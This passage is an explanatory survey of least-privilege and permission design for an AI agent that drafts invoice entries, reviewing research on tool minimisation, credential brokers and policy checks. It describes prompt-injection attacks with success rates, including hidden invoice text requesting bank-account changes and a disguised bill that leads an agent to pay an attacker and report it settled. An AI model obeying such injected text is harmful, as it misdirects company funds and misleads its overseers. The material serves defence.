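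The agent used the command line in 31% of its runs to search the release logs, so a method based on frequency of use classed the tool as necessary. But when Luo and colleagues removed it, the agent read copies of the same logs through the cloud tool. The misclassification matters because a command line is among the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

There are about 140 trillion combinations of 47 tools, too many to test. PRISM makes 512 trial runs per benchmark and trains a model on the results to predict whether a task will succeed with a given set of tools. It chooses runs where the prediction is uncertain, where the set contains many high-risk tools, or where few tools remain. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own tools, and assigns a new task to a role using only the task's description. If the assignment is doubtful, the agent starts with only the tools that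 the two most likely roles share, and a user has to confirm the others. Finally, PRISM searches for sets that would leave an attacker with few high-risk tools, even if the attacker starts from the most useful tool in the set.

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on three public benchmarks with 325 simulated tasks and 160 tools. The average number of tools available fell from 45.7 to 9.9, while the success rate went from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. On 486 prompt-injection cases from one of the benchmarks, the share in which the agent took at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that required writing or changing something, where removing access can't help.

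They also compared ways of predicting whether a task would succeed with some of its tools removed. The figures are the percentage of correct predictions:

| Method | One or two tools removed | Most tools removed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 66.8% | 55.4% |
| Asking the language model | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| Analysis of how the tools connect | 76.4% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 88.7% | 81.4% |

The third row shows the results of an automatic analysis of the tools' descriptions, so it gives little evidence of how well a person who knows the work would do. The poor result for frequency is more informative, because many companies decide which permissions to remove by looking at which ones their software has used.

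PRISM's predictions are still wrong often enough that I would use them only to choose which removals to try. The trials ran in simulations, whose tools return a narrower range of results than real systems do, and Luo and colleagues warn that the method may therefore look better than it is. The method also assumes that the mix of tasks stays stable. The trials used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer model might manage without a tool that these needed. The invoice company doesn't need predictions, because its five permissions make only 32 combinations and it can run its test invoices through all of them.

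### When there is more than one minimum

The permissions that remain can also depend on which ones the company removes first. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations each permission allows. For about 30–33% of the tasks Xu generated for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, several different sets of permissions were sufficient and none could be reduced. For Google the share was 3.2%. Xu built the tasks from the tables, so these aren't the rates that working agents would meet.

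One of the Google tasks is to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. One permission that allows this covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. The first is better if the company mainly fears leaks, because it opens fewer services to a manipulated agent, but the read-only one is better if the main concern is unwanted changes to data.

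The invoice company could face the same choice if its ERP system came with two ready-made roles, one with read-only access to all purchasing records and another that can read and edit only open orders. I would choose the first. The agent cannot send data out of the company, so letting it read extra records is less dangerous than letting it change an order to match a false invoice. Xu recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the access, which seems right because the choice depends on which harm the company most wants to avoid.

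### Showing a tool only when a step needs it

PRISM fixes the agent's set of tools before the work starts. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method called risk-aware causal gating, which recalculates the set at every step. Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also has a condition that a trusted source must confirm first. Software outside the model works out a sequence of calls that leads from the current state to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence. If a risky tool's condition isn't met, the software hides the tool and offers a step that could meet the condition, such as asking the user to confirm a recipient.

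To choose between sequences, the software adds up a cost for each step and a penalty for risk:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools count as 0, medium-risk tools as 1 and high-risk tools as 4, and the software chooses the sequence with the lowest score. The company sets λ, the weight on risk, higher or lower depending on how cautious it wants to be. With Iyer and Babu's default of λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the software prefers a low-risk sequence even if it takes seven more steps.

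They tested the method on their own benchmark, RiskGate, which has 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. The first test agent was a simple program that followed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the software showed only the tools that the next step required, regardless of risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With the full method, none succeeded, and the agent still completed every task. Tests with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same result, with attack success falling from 25% to zero.

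The zero is nearly guaranteed by design, because an agent can't call a tool that the software withholds. The 25% also reflects how Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, since 20 of the 80 tasks under attack contained a risky shortcut. The more informative finding is that the agent still finished its work with the tools hidden. However, the tasks were simulated, and the method needs an accurate description of every tool.

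The method failed when attackers could forge the confirmation, and the success rate of attacks went back up to 25%. For invoices, a manager's approval must therefore come from the manager's own action in the ERP system, never from an email that claims it. The method also does not stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to see, for instance by reading the wrong purchase order, so the company still needs the limits on records and fields in its permission table.

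### The lapsing subscription

In OpenAI's example of the document-signing subscription, limits on records and amounts aren't enough either. Suppose the fictional company lets its agent pay known suppliers up to $1,000, and the renewal costs $600 (again, illustrative figures). The supplier is known and the amount is under the limit, so the payment passes every check. But the renewal is also a contract, and nobody gave the agent the task of making contracts.

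The removal test must cover only the steps in the task statement, from the arrival of a message to a saved draft. The agent therefore doesn't need permission to renew the subscription, even though invoice processing may stop if it lapses. Keeping the company's services running is somebody else's task. If the agent were given permission to maintain everything its work depends on, it could also pay the electricity bill and renew the licence for the ERP system.

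An approval policy would stop an employee from going ahead with the renewal, and fixed validation rules would stop conventional software. For an agent, OpenAI recommends limiting its authority to the task and requiring an approval that the agent can't give itself. Routine invoices can then go through, while a new commitment needs a person's approval.

The base design gives the agent no payment tool. Still, a renewal can arrive as an ordinary-looking invoice, and a manager might routinely approve a draft for it. Under the task statement, the agent sends any invoice without a purchase order to a clerk and attaches its reason. The clerk can then ask whoever signed the original contract whether the company still wants the service.

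### Tasks that nobody specified

A serious objection is that an agent confined to a task statement loses some of its value, because people value agents for handling work that nobody described in advance. Surapani and colleagues say that this flexibility tempts developers to give agents broad tools and credentials from the start.

I think the objection is largely right for a general assistant. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. One common type of credential lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues. But the next request may be to fix a fault in the code, which requires write access, and the one after that may concern a different project. They conclude that no single fixed set of permissions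 suits such an assistant. They propose a small base of permissions plus temporary additions within limits set by the owner, but they haven't yet tested how well this works.

Invoice work is different because the variety is mostly in what the agent reads. An unfamiliar layout, or a note saying that four cases will follow next week, requires interpretation but not another permission. The agent still reads one message and the matching records, then produces one draft. It does this about 100 times a day, so the company soon learns whether the table is too restrictive. When an invoice doesn't fit, a clerk already knows how to handle it and usually has days to do so before the weekly payment run.

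Narrow scoping leaves clerks some invoices to process by hand. If, for illustration, 10% of invoices fell outside the task statement, clerks would handle ten a day. Many of those might be of one kind, such as credit notes, which suppliers send to reduce an earlier bill. The company could then write a second task statement for credit notes, with its own table, and leave the permissions for ordinary invoices unchanged.

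## Access to systems: accounts, tools and enforced rules

The mailbox and the ERP system can enforce the permission table only if they can identify which requests come from the invoice agent. This depends on the account the agent uses, and a company has three main options.

The quickest way to connect the agent is to give it a clerk's username and password, which also gives it all of the clerk's access. Clerks at the fictional company post approved invoices to the ledger, so an agent that should only create drafts could also post them. The ERP system would also record everything the agent did under the clerk's name, so nobody could tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent had created a false entry.

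With delegated rights, the clerk signs in herself and lets the agent use part of her access on her behalf. The agent can never do more than she can, and a well-designed system records both names.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It starts with no access, and the company adds what the program needs.

| Account | Access the agent inherits | What the logs can show |
|---|---|---|
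| A clerk's login | Everything the clerk can do, including posting | The clerk's name, whoever acted |
| Delegated user rights | The part of the clerk's access that she passes on | The agent and the clerk, if the system records both |
| The agent's own service account | Only what the company grants the agent | The agent, plus the run and the invoice if the harness supplies them |

Delegation suits an assistant that takes requests from many employees. If it used one service account with access to payroll, a trainee could use it to look up a manager's salary. With delegated rights, the payroll system would apply the trainee's own limits. But the invoice agent starts when a message arrives from outside, not when an employee makes a request. To use delegation, the company would have to give the agent a particular clerk's rights, and the agent's access would change whenever she was promoted or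 left. A separate service account is the better choice for this agent.

OpenAI likewise wants agents to have identities separate from those of employees. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a documented purpose. It warns that teams often never settle whether an agent acts as itself or for a user. When they don't, the logs may show which tool ran in an incident but not who authorised the action or under which role. Microsoft therefore wants each log entry to include the agent's identity, its role, the resource, the action, any user it acted for, and an identifier that links the steps of one run. With these entries, an investigator could trace a false draft back to the email that caused it.

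The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* applies broad limits to the account an agent runs under, operation-specific limits to each run, and user-specific limits to the user's token. The invoice agent needs only the account and run limits. Its account can read four kinds of record and create drafts, and each run covers one invoice.

### Credentials that expire with the task

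Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, points out that service accounts suit long-lived software such as payroll systems, and often come with broad access and keys that companies rarely replace. A run of the invoice agent might last a minute, but if its key stays valid for a year, a thief could use it for up to a year.

A credential broker reduces this risk. It is a trusted service that keeps the lasting secrets and issues temporary credentials, or tokens. For one invoice, it could work like this:

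1. A message arrives, and the harness asks the broker for access to process it.
2. The broker verifies the harness's identity, looks up the approved task and issues a token for this run. In Silverlock's design, the token names the agent, the task and whoever the agent acts for.
3. The model asks for a purchase order. The harness attaches the token and sends the request to the ERP system. The model sees only the order that comes back.
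4. The agent saves its draft, and the token expires.

AWS recommends token lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes, while Silverlock says a token should expire no later than the end of its task. OpenAI describes a harness that exchanges a token covering the whole task for narrower tokens, each limited to one action on one resource. RFC 8693, a published standard, already defines this kind of exchange.

Another standard, DPoP (RFC 9449), ties a token to a secret key that the harness holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Silverlock notes that DPoP's proof covers the type of request and the web address but not the contents. A harness with a valid token and key could therefore submit a draft for $840 or $84,000, so another control has to check the contents.

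The broker protects credentials from theft by keeping them hidden from the model, so hidden text in an invoice can't get the model to copy a password into a draft. But a manipulated model can still misuse a credential by making calls through the harness. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every credential its role might need, and argues for limiting credentials to those the current task requires. Even a manipulated agent can't misuse a credential that nobody has issued, so the invoice agent's token should cover only the five permissions in the table.

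When something goes wrong, the company has to both stop the run and revoke the agent's token. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its token valid in another system, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

### Roles, attributes and scopes

The ERP system uses the token to identify the calling agent. It must then determine what that agent may do, and business software has several ways to express these permissions.

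Surapani and colleagues describe the two most common kinds of access control. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as "invoice drafter", and gives the role to an account. Attribute-based access control checks details of the caller, the record, the action and the circumstances. The invoice drafter's role might allow it to read purchase orders, while an attribute rule also requires the order to be open and the request to come from the harness's own network. AWS suggests similar conditions for cloud systems, based on region, time of day and labels on the data.

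Microsoft advises companies to build roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams. A ready-made "accounts payable" role would probably be too broad by this standard because it would include posting.

Online services often use OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on someone's behalf without receiving their password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each covering a fixed set of operations. Suppose the company's ERP system has a scope called "invoices: write". The agent needs it to create a draft, but the same scope might also let it change the amount on an approved invoice or delete one, for any of the 600 suppliers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) illustrates the underlying problem with bank transfers, which a scope can permit but can't restrict to $100 for Bob.

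Even within these coarse limits, developers often request more access than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined nine connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used for services such as Gmail and Notion. Six requested broader scopes than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could change and delete emails although the interface described it as read-only. The companies may have corrected these connectors since.

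### What RFC 9396 adds

RFC 9396, or Rich Authorization Requests, is an extension of OAuth that lets an application ask for permission with specific values. For the paper invoice, with an illustrative order number, the difference could look like this:

| Detail | Scope "invoices: write" | Request under RFC 9396 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Any change to an invoice | Create |
| Result | Draft, approved or posted entry | Draft entry |
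| Supplier | Any of 600 | The stationery supplier |
| Purchase order | Any | 4471 |

If the company ever let an agent pay invoices, it could use the same method to authorise a payment of $840 to one supplier instead of payments in general.

*Beyond OAuth* objects that every call then needs its own grant, so a user may end up confirming each step. This is a problem for a personal assistant, but it matters less for invoices because the company can approve the task once and let the broker issue a grant for each invoice without asking anyone.

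The harder objection in *Beyond OAuth* is that even very fine scopes can't express a condition that connects two systems. For example, the order number in the agent's request should match the one printed on the emailed invoice, but the ERP system can't compare them because it never receives the email. The harness handles both the request and the email, so the company has to put this rule there. It may need to put the other details there too, because RFC 9396 only helps if the ERP system supports it.

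### A tool that does one job

Tool design can rule out much of what a scope still allows the agent to do. A tool called "send request to ERP system" would accept any operation the model requested, and even "save invoice" would let the model choose the supplier and the status of the entry.

The base design uses a tool called "draft entry for this invoice". The model supplies the items, quantities, total, account code and any differences, all of which it works out from the documents. The harness adds the number of the message and the purchase order. The tool's code always sets the status to "draft". A manipulated model can't request a posted entry because the tool has no field for the status. The tool also has no field for a bank account.

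Narrow tools take work to build and maintain, but for five small ones this cost seems modest.

Agent frameworks don't necessarily check how the model uses these tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let developers control which tools the model could call, but by default none checked whether a particular call, with its actual values, was authorised. The audit covered specific public versions, so later releases may differ.

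### Connectors that gain new actions

Many companies will use ready-made connectors instead of writing their own tools. These connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent discover and call another program's tools.

Suppose the company's ERP supplier publishes an MCP connector with the five operations the agent needs. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that was read-only. If the harness passes on every tool the connector lists, the agent could gain an "update supplier" tool that nobody at the company decided to grant. MCP doesn't prevent this. According to Silverlock, MCP's authorisation layer doesn't set policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the harness or the tool server has to do so.

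MCP also recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them, as Xu notes. This works well only if something limits the requests. In Silverlock's model, an agent can never request more than the approved task allows, so the invoice agent's broker would refuse access to the supplier master file even if the connector requested it.

An update can also change an approved tool. "Draft entry" might gain an optional setting that submits the draft for approval immediately. The supplier might rewrite the tool's description, which guides the model's behavior. Christodorescu and colleagues compare such descriptions to code that a program loads while running. Web developers can have a browser reject a script that has changed since they approved it, but agents lack comparable protections.

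The company can build a simple version itself. Its harness would store the approved name, description and arguments of each tool, compare them with the current ones at the start of every run, and block any tool that differs until the tool's owner has reviewed the change. This check wouldn't detect a change in the connector's behaviour if the description stayed the same. The agent's role in the ERP system would still limit the damage, as long as the connector uses the agent's account and not a more powerful one of its own.

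Add-ons can also be too broad from the start. *SkillScope* examined 68,312 published agent skills and found 6,590, nearly 10%, that took actions beyond the user's task.

### The policy check, step by step

Accounts, scopes and tools leave some conditions that no single system can enforce, such as the match between the order number and the invoice. The policy check covers these. It is a fixed rule that runs outside the model and allows or refuses each tool call:

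1. The model requests a call, for example a draft entry for order 4471.
2. The harness makes a fixed copy of the request with all its arguments. Silverlock requires this so that the call that runs is exactly the one the check approved.
3. The check finds the rules for that tool. A rule that forbids the call overrides one that allows it.
4. If a rule allows the call, the harness attaches the token and sends the fixed copy. If no rule does, the harness refuses.
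5. The ERP system applies its own limits to the request. Microsoft recommends that every system repeat the check instead of trusting the one before it.
6. The harness logs the request, the decision and the result.

A policy for the invoice agent could be as short as this:

```
This policy covers one run, which handles one message.
Refuse every call that no rule allows.

FORBID  every tool            if this run has already saved a draft
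ALLOW   read message          if it is the message that started this run
ALLOW   read purchase order   if the order is open,
                              its number appears in the message,
                              and this run has read no other order
ALLOW   read goods received   if they belong to the order this run has read
ALLOW   list accounts
ALLOW   draft entry           if this run has read the order and the
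                              goods received, and the account code
                              is on the list
```

Suppose the paper invoice contains hidden text that asks for another supplier's prices and a change of bank account. After reading order 4471 and the record of goods received, the model makes three calls:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read purchase order 4502 | Refused | This run has already read order 4471 |
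| Update supplier: replace the bank account | Refused | No rule allows this tool |
| Draft entry: 40 cases, $840, office supplies | Allowed | The run has read both records, and the code is on the list |

The attacker could easily have printed "4502" somewhere in the invoice, so only the limit of one order per run blocks the call for order 4502. The bank account is safe even if a connector update has just added the "update supplier" tool, because the policy blocks anything not listed in it.

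A draft that passes the check can still be wrong. The check can confirm that the account code exists, but not that it fits the purchase. If the model writes 40 cases when the warehouse counted 36, the call still passes unless the company adds a rule that compares the two numbers.

### Progent: rules on every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a general system of this kind, and revised it in May 2026. Its rules, much like those above, allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it can end the run, ask a person, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else. The invoice agent should probably stop after a refusal and leave the message to a clerk, because a call outside such a simple policy suggests an error or an attack.

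Progent is meant for agents whose tasks vary, so a language model writes most of the policy. The model writes a first version from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, which involves summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack. The policy model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

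That email could fool the policy model as well as the agent. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that answers questions about logical formulas, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change passes automatically if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. Every other change needs approval. In the example, restricting the Slack posts passes automatically, but adding a tool that sends email needs approval.

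Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. The researchers assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy.

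They also varied the approval process on AgentDojo. When the first policy was left unchanged, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. The researchers also attacked the policy model with text instructing it to allow all tools. Even with automatic approval, these attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

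Progent helps even when a model already resists most attacks. In AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it.

All of these figures come from Progent's developers. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only permitted calls. Leaving them out was reasonable for that test, but an attack that gets the invoice agent to write a false draft also uses only permitted calls, so the low percentages are little help in estimating how often it would succeed.

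### MiniScope: the fewest scopes for a plan

MiniScope starts from the OAuth scopes that services already offer, so nobody has to write rules for each tool. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. Software looks up which scopes permit each call, using a table drawn from the services' public documentation, and selects the set that covers the plan at the lowest cost. By default, a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. If x is 1 for a selected scope and 0 for any other, the software minimises

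total cost = Σ cost(scope) × x(scope)

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers every call in the plan. The choice is often not obvious. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one scope. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solution is unique, so two equally cheap sets might carry different risks.

The user then approves the selected scopes once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and blocks any call outside the approved scopes. Suppose a user asks the agent to answer an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, it needs full access to the mailbox, and the user sees a request for permission to delete messages, which she never asked the agent to do.

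The two systems compare as follows:

| | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | Software, from the services' documentation; the user approves |
| What the system checks | The tool and its arguments | Whether an approved scope covers the tool |
| Successful attacks | 39.9% to 1.0%, and 70.3% to 3.9% | Not measured |
| Completed tasks | About the same as without it | Not measured |
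| Speed | Not measured | 1–6% slower |

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. On the most complex requests, MiniScope raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. These times exclude the time users take to answer, which may matter more. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

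Progent's kind of rule suits the invoice agent better. MiniScope could keep the agent from deleting emails or posting entries, but an agent with permission to read purchase orders could read all of them. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit deliberately, because asking users about every record would teach them to click "allow" without reading.

### When the policy itself is wrong

A fixed check enforces its rule even when the rule is bad. If the invoice policy didn't limit the agent to one order per run, the check would let a forged invoice listing 200 order numbers expose all 200 orders to the model.

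Language models make mistakes when choosing permissions. Zhu and colleagues asked several models to choose the minimal scopes for a plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models matched it in 20–34%. The three stronger models usually granted enough access for the task, but they often granted too much, which is harder to notice than granting too little.

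Christodorescu and colleagues explain why it is hard to fit a policy to a task. A user might ask an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for software projects, and say that the work is done. A correct policy lets the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else, but the user mentions none of these limits. If she then asks for a summary of the issue, the software has to revise the policy, and by then the agent's context may already contain text from strangers.

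*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised this problem in a review of an earlier version of Progent, warning that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update to loosen the rules. In the current version, the solver would turn such an update into a request for approval, and the approver would decide whether to allow it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a stricter approach for coding agents. A model predicts the permissions the task needs, and software sets them as a fixed upper limit before the agent reads any project files. Text in those files can't raise the limit, but a wrong prediction stays in force until the task ends.

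The same review of Progent also calls manually written rules error-prone. On Agent Security Bench, hand-written rules cut the attack success rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for model-written rules, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

Whether a model should write the policy depends mostly on how often the task changes. A general assistant would need a new policy for almost every request, but the invoice agent uses the same one all month. An employee can write the policy, or check every line of a model's draft, and then test it with calls it should allow and calls it should block. Spending an afternoon on this is worthwhile because the policy will run for months.

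The policy will need changes later, but a refused call is only weak evidence that it is too strict. AWS says a common mistake is to expand an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating the cause. Silverlock adds that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. The policy's owner should therefore read the invoices that led to the refused calls before adding a rule, and apply the new rule only to future runs.

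The agent must have no way to edit the policy, the list of approved tools or its own role. AWS recommends setting a separate upper limit on the role's permissions, which still applies if someone later changes them. At the fictional company, that limit would exclude the supplier master file. If a hurried administrator gave the agent a broader role to fix a failed match, the agent still couldn't edit suppliers' bank account details.

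## Which payment details an invoice may decide

The policy check controls which tools the agent can call and on which records. A permitted call can still contain wrong values, and when the agent processes an invoice, many of the call's values come from whoever sent the invoice.

Norm Hardy named the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a machine shared by many customers. The compiler could write to a protected system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also tell it where to save debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no access to those records, but the compiler used its own access to write to the file the customer had named.

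The sender of an invoice has no account in the company's ERP system, so they can't use it to read an order, create a draft or move money. The agent can read orders and create drafts, and a careless design might also let it make payments. If the agent copies a bank account from the invoice into a payment, the sender has used the company's access to choose where the money goes.

Hardy's remedy was to require the customer to supply the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so the compiler never had to rely on its own rights. A supplier has no rights in the ERP system to pass on, but the company can decide which invoice details the sender is entitled to set.

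### Why the agent can't ignore the document

An agent told to ignore the invoice couldn't do its job, because the billed amount and the invoice number exist nowhere else. It could still work if told to ignore only commands in the invoice, but that wouldn't stop a false bill that contains no commands. Like an honest invoice, such a bill can state an amount, an account and a date for the agent to act on.

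The agent has to take some values from the invoice, even though a criminal may have written it and can make it look exactly like a supplier's. The company can limit the damage by deciding beforehand what each value can influence.

### The rule, field by field

For the fictional company, the rule could look like this:

| Detail | Role of the value on the invoice | Source of the final value |
|---|---|---|
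| Reference (invoice number) | Final | The invoice |
| Amount | Proposal | The invoice, up to a limit from the purchase order and the goods received |
| Due date | Proposal | Payment terms in the supplier master file |
| Supplier name | Comparison only | The supplier on the purchase order |
| Bank account | Comparison only | The supplier master file |

Only the supplier knows its own invoice number, so the sender can set the payment reference. A wrong reference does little harm. Someone could resend an old bill under a new number to get past the check for duplicates, but the ERP system can catch this by subtracting the quantities billed on earlier invoices. The field should accept only a short string of letters and digits, so that an attacker can't use it to write a message to the clerk.

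The amount needs a ceiling that the sender can't influence:

most the company owes = sum of (price on the order × quantity received)

For the paper invoice, the ceiling is 40 × $21 = $840, or $756 if only 36 cases arrived. The company can accept a lower amount, which might reflect a discount. Invoices often include delivery charges that the order doesn't mention, so the company may want to allow a tolerance above the ceiling. This should be small, because a dishonest supplier can add it to every bill. A $20 tolerance on all 2,000 monthly invoices would expose the company to $40,000 in overcharges a month (illustrative figures).

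A false due date can rush a fraudulent payment out before anybody notices, although the date alone doesn't divert any money. The ERP system should calculate the due date from the agreed payment terms. The draft can show the supplier's date next to the calculated one, and a clerk can decide whether to pay early.

The supplier name printed on an invoice is weak evidence of who sent it. Rimasauskas registered a company under the same name as the real manufacturer, and honest suppliers can have similar names too. The supplier's identity should therefore come from the purchase order, with the printed name used as a check.

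The sender still has some influence because he chooses which order number to print. If a forger prints the number of another supplier's open order, the draft will name that supplier. But any payment will go to that supplier's verified account, so the forger gains nothing. The sender can at most direct a payment to one of the 600 accounts already on file.

The bank account is the most important payment detail, and the company should never take it from the invoice. The agent's draft tool has no field for it, and the payment run uses the account on file. Fixed code in the ERP system can still compare the account printed on the invoice with the one on file and report a mismatch, which could be an early sign of the supplier swindle. The employee who maintains the master file then investigates without relying on anything in the invoice.

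The draft also contains a note about differences between the documents. If the model writes this note freely, it can copy in a false claim that the supplier has changed banks. To prevent this, the company can have fixed code calculate the differences and let the model choose only from a list of reasons, such as "quantity differs" or "price differs".

### A filter can't recognise a false bill

A company might prefer to install a filter that removes malicious text before the agent reads it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including four such filters. Its six sets of simulated tasks cover banking, Slack, travel, software projects, shopping and everyday errands. It used five main models, but only two were tested on all six sets.

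Earlier tests mostly relied on fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write an attack and place it in a document that the agent would read. The attacking model had no access to the agent or its defences. It revised the attack over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback.

PIGuard, one of the filters, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases overall and 56.3% of the banking cases. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed. With no attack present, the agent completed 43.9% of its tasks with the filter and 66.7% without it.

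In one banking case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file that an attacker partly controls. The fixed attack is a direct instruction to the AI assistant to send money elsewhere. PIGuard deletes that instruction, which leaves nothing to pay. The adapted attack reads like an ordinary bill, with a tiny fee, an account number and a notice that the payment details have changed. PIGuard passes it on unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker and reports the bill as settled.

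Progent did much better because it restricts tool calls instead of looking for suspicious text. With GPT-4o-mini, 8.2% of fixed attacks and 7.7% of adapted ones succeeded. Progent was less successful at preserving useful work in the newer, more varied tasks, which cover software projects, shopping and errands. The agent completed 6.7% of these tasks, down from 46.7% without a defence.

### Tasks that leave more to the document

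Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. These are the success rates of adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini in banking, Slack and travel:

| Kind of task | Example | No defence | PIGuard | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to this one | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| Parameters left open | Pay the bill in this file | 60.5% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
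| Action left open | Do everything on my to-do list | 79.2% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

Only four tasks left the action open, giving 24 attack cases, so the last row is imprecise. The pattern also did not appear in the everyday errands, where the agent read similar outside material whatever the user asked. With another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, 20.8% of adapted attacks on the open-ended tasks succeeded against Progent.

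The company has fixed the agent's action, creating a draft, but the agent still needs an amount and a reference from the invoice. The company takes the bank account from the master file, so an invoice can't set the detail a thief most wants to control, and the task is closer to fully specified.

### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, so its results are a poor guide to the best current models. With no defence in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, but only 8.7% against GPT-5.4 mini (2026) and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025). A company could easily conclude from these figures that a good small model needs no further protection.

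A harsher test points the other way. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, combined two automated attack methods with 144 hours of work by seven human experts. They tried every attack found by either the experts or the software on six models doing banking tasks, and counted a case as lost if any attack worked:

| Model | Cases lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% |
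| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% |

This way of counting produces higher figures than AutoDojo's, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. But attackers can clearly succeed against Haiku 4.5 more often than they did in AutoDojo. The larger models are much more resistant, and their successors may be better still. Even so, a model that a persistent attacker can fool in one banking case out of seven shouldn't decide where money goes.

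Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Models are less likely to follow instructions in images. The conversion reduced Haiku 4.5's losses from 97.6% to 9.5%, but Opus 4.7's only from 14.3% to 11.9%. It isn't well suited to invoices, because models can misread exact strings in images, such as invoice numbers, and the defence doesn't cover attacks that already arrive as images, such as scanned invoices.

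Strong models also rely too much on misleading working material. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2026) gave agents harmless tasks but tampered with the accompanying examples, summaries and reference files. In the 25 cases of this type, attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time on average. The rate was 64.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 32.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. None of these cases involved invoices, but an invoice is also working material for the agent that processes it.

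### Tracking where each value came from

The field-by-field rule is a simple case of information-flow control, which records where each value came from and restricts where it can go. In the most basic version, software labels every value as trusted or untrusted. Text from the mailbox is untrusted, while an account in the master file is trusted. If software calculates a new value f(a, b) from a and b, then

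f(a, b) is trusted only if a and b are both trusted.

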